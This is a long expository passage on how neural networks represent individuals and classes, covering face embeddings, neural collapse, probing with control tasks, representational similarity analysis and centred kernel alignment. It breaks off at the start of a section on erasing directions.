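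*On thinking of kinds* leaves individuals aside, but *Teleosemantics and Swampman* includes them, because an individual's properties also go together for a reason. Minnow's limp, her miaow and the tear in her ear occur together because they belong to one cat. If those correlations tuned a cell, it represents Minnow. If Pickle turns up with the same limp and the same tear, the cell will respond, wrongly representing Pickle as Minnow. This improves on the simple causal reply, on which the state would be about Pickle because Pickle caused it. What the cell represents depends instead on what caused the learning, so the system can mistake one individual for another. If both cats had helped to tune the cell, it would confuse the two, as some of our own concepts do.

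The drawback of teleosemantics is that it makes content depend on history. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* accepts that an exact copy of a person, assembled by chance in a swamp, would have no thoughts about that person's mother. By the same reasoning, a network whose random starting weights happened to match those of a trained network would not represent what the trained network represents.

Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics*, objects that what a cell represents should depend on what it responds to now. He cites an experiment in which monkeys first learned to tell cats from dogs and then had to respond to other features, such as long legs. Some cells that had responded to cats came to respond to long-legged animals. A theory based on history seems to imply that these cells still represented cats. On Usher's view, a cell represents whatever its activity shares the most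 mutual information with. But mutual information favours combined classes, as it did with cats and foxes. If Minnow and Pickle visit equally often and set off the cell equally well, the cell most plausibly represents the pair, or the type of cat they both belong to.

Ryder's account doesn't transfer easily to an ordinary classifier. It assumes that evolution designed the cortex to find sources of correlation, but learning that a certain torn ear goes with a certain limp doesn't help a network that only has to learn the label "cat". A network that learns to recognize individuals is a fairer test of the account.

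### Face recognition

Cottrell's network could name eleven people because it had output units for their names. Modern face-recognition networks usually have to deal with people who were not in the training set, so engineers train them to produce a vector, called an embedding, that they can compare with other embeddings. In *FaceNet* (2015), Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin did this with groups of three photographs. Two show the same person, and the third shows someone else. If d(a, p) is the distance between the embeddings of the two matching photographs, and d(a, n) is the distance from the first of them to the stranger's, the loss is

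max(0, d(a, p)² − d(a, n)² + 0.2)

Suppose the squared distances are 0.5 for the matching pair and 0.6 for the stranger. The loss is 0.1, so training moves the matching pair closer together and the stranger farther away. Once the squared distances are 0.4 and 0.9, the loss is zero. After many adjustments, photographs of the same person lie close together, whatever the lighting or expression.

The usual test at the time was Labeled Faces in the Wild, in which a system judges whether two photographs show the same person. FaceNet classified 99.63% of the 6,000 pairs correctly, making about 22 mistakes. *ArcFace* (Deng et al., 2019) reached 99.83%, or about 10 mistakes, with a different loss that also separates people by a margin. However, most of the mismatched pairs show unrelated people, so the test barely measures how well a system tells lookalikes apart.

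If the stranger is a twin whose photograph has the same pixels as the first one, d(a, n) is zero and the loss can never fall below 0.2. Training then penalizes the network for confusing the twins, even though it has no way to tell them apart. If the photographs differ slightly, the network can learn to use a mole or the shape of an ear. Its groupings become narrower, but they are still based on how faces look.

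Lopes quotes Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who say that a network that recognizes pictures of the baseball player Derek Jeter treats them as "a category of similar pictures" and has no idea of Jeter as an individual. That fairly describes the information available to the network, but it leaves out the standard used to train it. The people who collect the photographs sort them by who is in them, so they include a picture of Jeter as a boy even if it looks quite different, and exclude a picture of a lookalike however similar it is. On a view like Ryder's, one could argue that a unit trained on Jeter's photographs represents Jeter, because he is the reason they have so much in common.

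That argument doesn't apply to someone whose face is new to the network. The first time the network processes that face, it maps it to the same point as the face of anyone else who looked the same, and nothing in its training connects that point with this person. The embedding is best understood as representing a very narrow type, a face that looks like this.

A face-recognition system comes to refer to a particular person when someone enrols. Suppose Anna sets up her phone to unlock with her face. The phone stores an embedding of her face and later compares it with the embedding of whoever picks up the phone. The stored embedding is Anna's because she was in front of the camera when the phone made it, and the phone uses it to check whether a later user is her. If Anna's twin unlocks the phone, the phone has misidentified the twin as Anna, even though the network has described the twin's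 face correctly. If the twin had enrolled instead, the phone could have stored exactly the same numbers, but it would then be an error for it to unlock for Anna.

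## What training to classify does to classes and single inputs

Anna's phone can tell her from most other people because the network gives different faces different embeddings. A network that only has to output "cat" doesn't need to distinguish the cats Minnow and Pickle, and training tends to move their vectors together. How far this goes matters to both accounts of content. If all cats produced the same vector, no part of the state would vary with the individual cat. If all the class centroids were equally far apart, the distances between them would no longer reflect that cats are more like dogs than like trucks.

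### How photographs come together by class

Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, looked for the layers where photographs of the same class form groups. They ran 90,000 photographs from ImageNet, 300 from each of 300 classes, through ResNet152, a trained convolutional network with about 150 layers. In each layer they found every photograph's 30 nearest neighbours and measured what share belonged to the same class as the photograph. The average share was 10% at layer 142 and 72% nine layers later. In the ten other networks they tested, the sharpest rise also came near the end.

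They also looked for density peaks, places where the vectors are packed more closely than in the surrounding space. Their method, which doesn't use the class labels, finds each local maximum of density and assigns every other photograph to the same peak as its nearest neighbour in a denser spot. If the dip between two peaks is too shallow to be statistically reliable, the method merges them.

| Layer of ResNet152 | Main density peaks |
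|---|---|
| Input | Two, roughly light images and dark images |
| 34 | One |
| 97 | Two, mostly animals and mostly artefacts |
| 142 | The same two, with 97% of the photographs |
| 145 to 148 | Groups of related classes, such as spiders, birds or ships, and some single classes |
| Output | Roughly one for each class |

The first layers therefore remove a grouping that is useless for the task before later layers build a useful one. The most central photographs at layer 34 were very plain, often a blob on a uniform background. One of them was among the 30 nearest neighbours of 75,663 other photographs.

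Some peaks at the output are more separate than others. If we join the peaks with the shallowest dips between them first, the animal classes form a tree that divides mammals from other animals and puts similar breeds of dog together. The labels can't have supplied this arrangement. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so a network that gives the correct class "cat" a probability of 0.6 has the same loss whether the other 0.4 goes to "dog" or "truck". The arrangement must come from the photographs and from how the network processes them, which fits the similarity account.

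Information about classes builds up gradually, even though the peaks appear suddenly. Doimo (2025), in *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, trained a separate linear classifier on each of several layers of the same network. The classifiers' accuracy on the 300 classes rose almost steadily with depth, and their accuracy at telling animals from artefacts stopped improving around layer 124, long before the two large peaks broke up. The timing of the peaks depends on the type of network. In a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, they began to appear after the seventh of 24 blocks.

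Doimo also followed a ResNet152 through 90 epochs (passes through the training set). The number of peaks at the output grew from 57 to 394. After one epoch, 90% of a photograph's neighbours were already on the same side of the division between animals and artefacts, while the peaks for single classes took all of training to separate. By the end, the network labelled about 77% of its training photographs correctly.

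### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied what happens when training goes on much longer. The terminal phase begins when a network labels practically all its training examples correctly. The loss is still above zero, because the correct answers have probabilities below 1, and further training pushes them closer to 1. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 models, using three types of network and seven sets of images with equal numbers of examples in each class. In the last hidden layer they found four tendencies, which they named neural collapse:

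1. The activation vectors for each class converge on the class centroid.
2. Measured from their common centre, the centroids become equally long, with equal angles between them that are as wide as possible.
3. The output weights for each class come to point in the same direction as its centroid.
4. The network's answer becomes the class with the nearest centroid.

We can measure the first tendency with the same ratio we used to measure how stable one cat's vector was across views, but calculated for classes instead of individual items. A ratio of zero would mean that every cat in the training set produces exactly the same vector.

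The angle in the second follows from a short calculation. Let m₁, …, m_K be the centroids of K classes, measured from their common centre and scaled to length 1. Because they are equally long and centred, they add up to zero. If every pair has the same cosine c, the squared length of their sum is

0 = K + K(K − 1)c, so c = −1/(K − 1)

The K comes from multiplying each vector by itself, and the other term from the K(K − 1) ordered pairs of different vectors. With three classes, the cosine is −0.5 and the centroids form an equilateral triangle. With K = 10, the cosine is −1/9, an angle of about 96°. The squared distance between two centroids is then 2 − 2c = 2.22, so all 45 pairs are 1.49 apart. This figure is called a regular simplex, and it needs at least K − 1 dimensions, or nine for ten classes.

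The fourth tendency follows from the second and third. Let h be an activation vector, measured from the same centre. Its squared distance from a centroid m is

|h|² − 2(m · h) + |m|²

The first term is the same for every class. The last term is too, because the centroids are equally long. The nearest centroid is therefore the one with the largest product m · h. Since the output weights are proportional to the centroids, that class also gets the highest score. Papyan and colleagues proved that the other two properties follow from the first two if the output layer is the best possible one for the vectors it receives.

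They also point out that no two classes are then more easily confused than any other two. This is true of the regions around the centroids, which all have the same shape. But where a new photograph lands depends on the earlier layers, so a photograph of a fox may still be more likely to land near the cat centroid than near the truck centroid.

### What exact collapse erases

After exact collapse, a photograph of Minnow asleep on a rug and one of Pickle halfway up a tree produce the same vector if both were in the training set. The cats don't have to look exactly alike, as they did in the duplicate argument. CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, has 50,000 training images in ten equal classes. Identifying one image takes log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, but a collapsed layer identifies only the class, which is log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits. An occurrence of the vector could then be about Minnow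 only because of what caused it, although earlier layers may still distinguish the photographs.

Exact collapse also removes the similarity structure among the classes. Suppose further training moves the small network's centroids to (0.9, 0.5) for cat, (0.3, 0.85) for dog and (0.3, 0.15) for truck. Each pair of centroids is then about 0.7 apart, and exchanging the labels "dog" and "truck" leaves the distances between classes unchanged.

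| Centroids | Cat to dog | Cat to truck | Dog to truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Original, labels exchanged | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Collapsed | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Collapsed, labels exchanged | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The exchange is easy to detect in the original network. In the collapsed one, it changes none of the distances, and neither would any other reassignment of the labels. Ten collapsed classes have 10! = 3,628,800 possible labellings, all with the same distances and angles. The network does not mix up its classes, because its output weights still connect each point with the right output unit. But no one could work out which point is the cat's from the distances and angles alone.

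This is a serious problem for Churchland's second account, on which a centroid's content depends only on where it lies relative to the others, because all ten centroids would have the same content. It is also a problem for O'Brien and Opie's resemblance theory, because equidistant points satisfy the definition of a homomorphism however we assign the kinds to them, just as the broken layer that gave (0, 0) for every photograph did. Maley's requirement of a resolution may rule out every assignment, but it can't identify the correct one.

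Laakso and Cottrell's measure also stops being informative. If two collapsed networks have learned the same classes, then in each network every distance within a class is zero and all distances between classes are equal, so the correlation between their full lists of distances is 1. If we compare only the centroids, the distances don't vary and the correlation is undefined.

Collapse is no threat to indicator theories, or to Shea's account, for which collapsed classes are ideal clusters.

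### Fine structure inside a collapsed class

Real networks train for a finite time, so some variation within each class always remains. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether this variation carries information. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as cats with ships and aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 with only the five merged labels. The network collapsed by the usual measures, yet each of its five clusters contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes.

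To test how well the small clusters matched the original classes, Yang and colleagues split each larger cluster in two with a clustering method that doesn't use labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the ten resulting groups. Because the groups had no names, they paired each group with an original class in whichever way gave the highest score. The classifier was right on more than 93% of new photographs, about as accurate as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The small clusters were still there after 1,000 epochs.

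Both findings can be true because the usual measures compare variation within a class with distances between classes. If cats and ships lie 0.01 apart and each has a scatter of only 0.001, they are easy to separate. But on a scale that includes another cluster at a distance of 1, the two look like a single point.

The surviving difference here is between two very different types. Yang and colleagues also trained a network on the 20 official superclasses of CIFAR-100, which group similar things together. It separated bicycles and motorcycles from buses and trains, but it mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters. Two tabby cats are more alike than a crab and a lobster, so the experiment gives little reason to expect a collapsed layer to keep individual cats apart. The fine structure also depended on the type of network and did not appear in VGG networks.

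Relations between classes can also persist after apparent collapse. In another experiment, each CIFAR-10 class was split at random into two halves with different labels. Early in training, the network formed ten clusters, as if it had been trained on the original labels. By the end, it separated all 20 new classes, but the two halves of each original class remained closer to each other than to the other classes.

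*Structure Before Collapse* (2026) reports a similar order of events in networks that learned to predict the next word of a text. Pairs of classes shared two, one or no attributes. Early in training, the networks' states were more similar for classes that shared more attributes. Later this pattern weakened and the classes moved towards equal distances, especially in larger models. The paper concludes that the states reflect similarity of meaning only temporarily, before collapse. But traces of this similarity survived 1,000 epochs in the image networks, and many networks are trained for far fewer. Doimo's ResNet152 had not even reached the terminal phase, which may be why its peaks were still arranged in a hierarchy.

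### How close ordinary networks come

Collapse occurs mainly in the last hidden layer, but milder versions occur earlier. Parker, Onal and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks*, measured it throughout three networks on five image datasets. In most cases, variation within classes fell steadily through the early layers and then levelled off, while the angles between centroids kept widening through the last layer. Information about single inputs therefore shrinks relative to the differences between classes well before the classes become nearly equidistant.

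The early fall seems to conflict with the late peaks in ImageNet. Doimo and colleagues suggest that simpler sets of images have fewer levels of categories to disentangle, so the images in them come together more gradually. CIFAR-100, the hardest set that Parker and colleagues used, was also the exception to their pattern, since the variation within its classes did not fall much during training.

The training method also affects collapse. Most training includes weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse*, carried out more than 3,900 training runs with different optimizers, the rules that turn the gradient of the loss into changes in the weights. They found that weight decay was necessary for collapse in practice, and that how it was applied made a difference. The optimizer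 Adam adds the shrinkage to the gradient before rescaling the step for each weight, while AdamW shrinks the weights separately. The table gives results for a ResNet9 trained on pictures of clothing, with the change since the start of training in brackets. A value of zero would mean exact collapse.

| Optimizer | Variation within classes | Departure from the simplex | Mismatch of weights and centroids |
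|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 0.05 (−99.3%) | 0.29 (−63.0%) | 0.35 (−75.1%) |
| Adam | 0.04 (−99.5%) | 0.29 (−63.9%) | 0.29 (−79.5%) |
| AdamW | 0.20 (−97.2%) | 0.54 (−32.4%) | 0.78 (−45.2%) |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that AdamW does not lead to collapse. The sum of the output weights over all the classes supports this conclusion. It must be zero after collapse, because the vectors of a simplex add up to zero, but under AdamW it grew.

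Even with SGD (stochastic gradient descent, the simplest of the three optimizers), the variation within classes had almost vanished, while a good part of the departure from the simplex remained. The columns use different scales, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the classes were clearly not yet equidistant. For the similarity account to hold, the remaining differences in distance must follow similarity, with shirts staying closer to coats than to sandals, but the figures don't show whether they do.

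Theory gives reasons to expect more collapse in deeper networks. Most earlier proofs treated each activation vector as a free variable, and so ignored the similarities between the input photographs. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025), in *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, dropped that simplification and proved that when these networks reach the lowest possible value of the loss plus a penalty on large weights, they are approximately collapsed, and more closely so the deeper they are. Ordinary training may not reach that optimum, and *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard methods do not enforce collapse.

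All these results concern training examples. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that a ResNet18's vectors for new images did not collapse in the same way as its vectors for training images. A new photograph of Minnow can therefore produce a distinct vector, and the fox's vector can still lie between the cat and dog centroids, even if those centroids are no closer to each other than to the truck centroid.

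### Unequal and crowded classes

The simplex also depends on having equal numbers of examples in each class. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) review the unequal case in *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*. The vectors of each class still converge on its centroid, but the angles between classes vary with the number of examples. If the imbalance is extreme, the output weights of the rare classes merge into a single vector, an effect called minority collapse. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that minority collapse also occurs in contrastive learning, which trains a network by comparing examples, much as FaceNet's training does.

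Unequal distances of this kind would not help the resemblance theory. They might let us tell the cat centroid from the others, but only because the training set contained more photographs of cats, which has nothing to do with what cats are like.

Li and colleagues prove that averaging the loss within each class first, and then across classes, restores the simplex at the loss's minimum. With 900 cats and 100 foxes, each fox then counts nine times as much as each cat. Li and colleagues also consider output units for classes with no training examples. If the small network had units for "fox" and "wolf" but was trained on neither, the best weights for the two units would be identical, and at right angles to those for cat, dog and truck.

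A layer can also have too few dimensions for its classes to be equidistant. In a plane, three points can be equidistant but four can't. On a square, each corner is closer to its neighbours than to the opposite corner, so only 8 of the 24 possible labellings preserve the distances between classes. *Neural collapse in the orthoplex regime* (2026) describes the figures that replace the simplex when there are more than d + 1 classes in d dimensions. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, studied the case of far more classes than dimensions, which is common in language models and face recognition. They found that the vectors within a class still converge, and that the classes spread out to maximize the smallest margin between any class and the rest.

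In these cases the crowding makes the distances unequal, whatever the classes are. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) describes a task in which the relations among the classes shape the layer. A network receives two whole numbers from 0 to 96 and has to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 97, so 60 and 50 give 13. The 97 possible remainders are its classes. A simplex would need 96 dimensions, but the output weights settle on a circle in two dimensions, where neighbouring classes always differ by the same amount, though not necessarily by 1.

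Tan and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. The simplex separates the classes better, but this lowers cross-entropy by less than a fixed amount, however many classes there are. The circle needs simpler weights, which reduces the weight decay penalty by an amount that grows in proportion to the number of classes. The circle is therefore the better solution once weight decay exceeds a certain strength.

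On the circle, only 194 relabellings leave all the distances unchanged (97 rotations, each with or without a reflection). On a simplex, all 97! relabellings would, a number with 152 digits. The answers can be ordered around a circle because adding 1 to either input always moves the correct answer on by 1, and the network has to learn this relation. A classifier that sorts cats, dogs and trucks has no such relation to learn, and its loss treats the three labels as unrelated.

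## Methods for decoding content

In a fully collapsed layer, the distances between classes don't show which class is which, yet the output layer still classifies every vector correctly. An investigator who only compared distances would miss class information that they could find by predicting the class from the vectors. Before treating a measurement as evidence about content, we therefore need to know what the method computes and what else could have produced the same result.

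### Probes

A probe is a small model that learns to predict some property of the input from a layer's activation vectors. The investigator fixes the network's weights, runs labelled inputs through it, records the vector h for each, and trains the probe on some of them. The result is the probe's accuracy on the rest. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used linear probes, which have no hidden layer of their own:

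probabilities = softmax(Wh + b)

W and b are the probe's weights and biases. A classifier's output layer does the same calculation, so a linear probe trained to predict the classes estimates how well the classifier could do if its output layer were attached directly to the probed layer. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the probes' error fell from 99% on the input to 31% after the last block of layers.

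Later layers hold information about the class in a more usable format, but they don't contain more of it. Each layer computes its activations from the previous layer alone, so it can lose information but can't add any. Alain and Bengio compare a picture of a lion with a printout of the picture file's bytes. The printout contains more information, but a person couldn't recognize the lion from it quickly enough to escape.

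A probe can have a low error even if training did not put the information into a usable form. In a small, untrained network for handwritten digits, the probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across the layers, because random weights can make the digits easier to separate.

### Control tasks

A probe has its own weights, so it may have learned the answer instead of reading it from the layer. Suppose we want a linear probe to tell animals from trucks using the small network's two activations, h₁ and h₂. The probe 10h₁ − 4 classifies all three centroids correctly. Now suppose we label each class by coin toss, and cats and trucks get heads while dogs get tails. The probe 16 − 5h₁ − 40h₂ classifies the centroids correctly under these labels too.

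| Centroid | Score for "animal" | Probability | Score for "heads" | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 5 | 0.99 | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| Dog | 3 | 0.95 | −3.5 | 0.03 |
| Truck | −3 | 0.05 | 3.5 | 0.97 |

A straight line can divide three points in a plane in any way, unless the points lie on a line. The probe's success with "animal" therefore shows only that the classes have different vectors. Success would be stronger evidence with ten classes scattered across a plane, because a straight line can produce only 92 of the 1,024 possible labellings. But ten collapsed classes occupy nine dimensions, where a linear probe can produce all 1,024. It can decode the property *animal* from a collapsed layer, but it can decode labels assigned to the classes by coin toss just as easily.

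Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, turned this idea into a standard check. They trained probes on the language model ELMo to predict each word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same at every occurrence, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

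| Probe | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The largest probe was barely better than the linear one at the real task, but far better at memorizing random tags. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words may be easier to recognize from the first layer, which would help with both the real task and the random tags.

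*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes this design, arguing that "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task, so the best strategy there is pure memorization. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a layer can't help with a random task. It describes a probe that scored 74.48% on random tags. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, this probe was the least selective of those compared, although another test had suggested the opposite.

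That doubt seems justified, because a probe can predict a word's random tag only if the layer distinguishes that word from others. The same method could test whether a classifier's layer distinguishes individual cats. We could assign each cat one of two labels by coin toss and train a linear probe to predict the labels from several photographs of each cat. If the probe also gave the right labels for new photographs of the same cats, this high control score would show that the layer distinguishes at least some of them.

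Researchers also adapt the control to the shortcut they suspect a probe is using. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which states from a language model's chain of reasoning would let the model recover the right answer. Earlier states led to the right answer more often, so a probe could score well just by recognizing a state's position. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes outscored the controls, by an average of 0.28 for one model and 0.26 for the other, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

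High selectivity shows that a probe can read a property from a layer more easily than it can read a random labelling, but not that the network itself uses the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that high selectivity indicates that a layer "genuinely encodes" the property, which is true in the first sense but doesn't establish the second. A linear probe can fail because the property is absent or because the layer encodes it in a non-linear way, though *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers often take low accuracy to mean that the property is absent.

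### Naming a unit or a direction

Probes test for a property that the investigator already has in mind. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) reviews three ways to look for concepts that a network learned without labels for them.

Network dissection assigns concepts to single units. It finds the part of each image that most strongly activates a unit and compares it with regions that a separate program has labelled. Its developers reported that a network trained to recognize scenes had learned the concept of an airplane, which helped it to classify airfields and hangars. Feature visualization adjusts an artificial image until it activates a unit as strongly as possible, and a person then interprets the image. Testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, finds directions in a whole layer. The user supplies examples of a concept and random counterexamples,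 and a linear classifier finds the boundary that best separates the layer's activation vectors for the two sets. The direction at right angles to the boundary represents the concept. The better it aligns with the direction for an output class, the more strongly the layer associates the two.

Räz argues that examples can't determine which concept a network has learned. They are only part of the concept's extension, the set of things that fall under it, and many concepts cover the same examples. In the small network, the average of the cat and dog centroids is (0.8, 0.3), and subtracting the truck centroid gives the direction (0.7, 0). The cat and dog photographs are examples of animals, but also of furry things, things with legs and things without wheels, so the subtraction gives the same direction for all of these concepts.

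Network dissection is also limited to a fixed list of concepts. The best match on the list may still be wrong, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called the problem of a bad lot. Having people inspect the images doesn't solve this, because they may see a plane where the network is responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars. Feature visualization needs no examples, but someone still has to interpret the picture it produces, and the constraints that make the picture look natural can introduce artefacts. Some units also respond to unrelated things, such as cats and cars.

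Räz recommends combining methods that have different weaknesses, and testing them on synthetic images with labels for intermediate concepts such as body parts and textures. Testing on synthetic images looks more promising, because pictures of hairless cats and furry trucks could help distinguish a representation of "animal" from one of "furry thing" even if the original photographs could not.

### Representational similarity analysis

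Representational similarity analysis (RSA) doesn't ask about one property at a time. Like Laakso and Cottrell's earlier measure, it compares the distances between one system's responses with the distances between another's. Each system's distances form a table called a dissimilarity matrix. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the two systems' responses to input i, the score is

RSA = correlation of |xᵢ − xⱼ| with |yᵢ − yⱼ| over all pairs i < j

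Laakso and Cottrell used the ordinary correlation, but many researchers use Spearman's rank correlation, which considers only the order of the distances. For m pairs whose ranks differ by d₁, d₂ and so on, with no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (m(m² − 1))

The second table needn't come from a network. Suppose people rate how different our three classes are on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Pair | Distance in the network | Rank | Human rating | Rank |
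|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.28 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cat and truck | 0.81 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Dog and truck | 0.61 | 2 | 8 | 2 |

The ranks agree for every pair, so ρ is 1. The ordinary correlation is 0.96, because the network puts dogs and trucks closer together, relative to the other pairs, than people do. Three distances can be ordered in only six ways, so a network with an arbitrary arrangement would have about a one in six chance of matching perfectly. With ten classes there are 45 distances, and a perfect match would be hard to explain as luck.

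The meaning of a high score also depends on the choice of the second table. *Computation as transformation of representational geometries*, Adeli's tutorial on a digit classifier, includes code that can make a table from the class labels alone. In that table, any two different digits are equally far apart, so a layer that matches it closely has separated the classes but need not reflect any similarities between them.

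### Centred kernel alignment

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares similarities instead of distances. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it as one of the most widely used measures for comparing networks. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for this purpose. Let X be a matrix with one row per input and one column per unit, and let Y be the matrix for the other network. After subtracting the average from each column, we calculate

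K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ

The entry of K in row i and column j is the product xᵢ · xⱼ, which is large when the two vectors are long and point the same way. CKA treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

This is the linear version of CKA. Other versions replace the product with a different measure of similarity, but Kornblith and colleagues found that the main alternative gave similar results. For the small network and the three-unit network we compared it with earlier, CKA is 0.975. If we swap the second network's dog and truck centroids, CKA falls to 0.18. The same swap lowered the correlation of distances to −0.86, but CKA can't go below zero.

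Both methods ignore some differences between networks. The table includes canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method for finding weighted sums of units that correlate across two networks.

| Change to one network's vectors | RSA (straight-line distance) | Linear CKA | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift them all equally | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Rotate or reflect the space | No effect | No effect | No effect |
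| Stretch the space uniformly | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Stretch some directions more than others | Changes the score | Changes the score | No effect |

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity measure that also ignores uneven stretching is useless when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs. With three inputs and three units, for example, a suitable stretch can usually move the three vectors to any other three positions, so nothing about their arrangement is left to compare. The reason to ignore stretching is that the next layer's weights can compensate for it and leave every output the same. If a measure doesn't ignore it, rescaling a network can change the similarity scores without changing the network's behaviour. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adds that some operations of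 this kind, such as batch normalization, do change what a network does.

When Kornblith and colleagues compared networks that had different random starting weights, CKA could match each layer with its counterpart, while the older measures could not. This shows that the networks process their inputs in a similar order, but not that the similarities CKA detects are similarities in content.

### Similarity that comes from the inputs

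Two networks can arrange their vectors similarly because some inputs already resemble each other. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) made two scrambled networks by adding different random noise to every weight of a trained ResNet-18. The similarity between their first layers, measured by CKA, was 0.99. It was only 0.95 between the trained network and a version trained further on a similar set of images.

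To correct for this, Cui and colleagues made a table K⁰ of the similarities between the input images. They subtracted αK⁰ from each network's table, choosing α to minimize the remainder, and compared the remainders. The scores became 0.43 for the scrambled pair and 0.72 for the trained pair, which is the expected order.

The correction works best in early layers. Cui and colleagues also tested whether 50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 were more similar to a network trained on ImageNet than scrambled networks were to one another. In the fourth of eight blocks, ordinary CKA detected this greater similarity for none or 28% of the 50, depending on the scrambling method, while the corrected version detected it for all of them. From the fifth block on, neither version detected it for more than 4%.

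The same correction would be a good check on Townsend's colour networks, whose hidden layers matched the Munsell arrangement but also resembled the networks' inputs. However, the correction could remove too much, since a similarity that a network keeps from the input to help with the task may be part of what the layer represents.

A badly chosen set of stimuli can also produce a misleading match. Suppose all the cats and dogs in our photographs are on grass and all the trucks are on roads. A network that responded only to the background would put cats close to dogs and far from trucks, and its distances would match the human ratings. Correcting for pixel similarity might not reveal this, so we would need photographs of cats on roads and trucks on grass.

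### Dominance by simple features

Even with well-chosen inputs, distances may reflect only part of what a network computes. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to output two unrelated features of a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned to output both perfectly on new strings. But Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) report in *Representation biases* that the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%.

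Variance grows with the square of distance, so a tenfold difference in variance means roughly a threefold difference in distance. If two strings that differ only in the easy feature are 1 apart, two that differ only in the hard feature are about 0.32 apart, and two that differ in both are about 1.05 apart. The hard feature therefore adds only about 5% to the distance between strings that already differ in the easy one.

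A bias toward easy features can badly distort the results of representational similarity analysis (RSA). Lampinen and colleagues found that two networks trained on hard features could look less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only easy ones. One of the main reasons they give is that networks learn easy features first, and training the hard feature first reduced the bias. Another is that hard features can be computed in several ways. For instance, to detect that exactly one of two digits is 1, a network can check for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first", and these methods produce different distances between inputs.

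The easiest feature to learn doesn't always dominate a network's internal states. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks to report the colour, texture and shape of an object in a picture, colour dominated in ordinary convolutional networks but shape dominated in ResNets, although both learned colour most easily. So we can't assume a fixed bias and correct for it. A good match with human ratings might mean only that people and the network both respond strongly to a few obvious features.

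Like the results from Townsend's smaller face networks, these results cast doubt on basing content on distance. If content depends on distance, two networks that reliably report the same hard feature may differ in content more than two that report different features. Someone who accepts the theory could coherently reply that the networks represent the strings differently but give the same answers, but content would then be a poor guide to what a network can do.

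The 2025 paper's extreme case is homomorphic encryption, which calculates with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Such a system can produce correct results even though its internal patterns don't resemble what it is calculating.

### Erasing and altering directions

To find out whether a network uses the information in a layer, an investigator can change the activation vector, let the later layers run as usual and check the output. One method is to erase a direction. If w is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the new vector is

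h′ = h − (h · w)w

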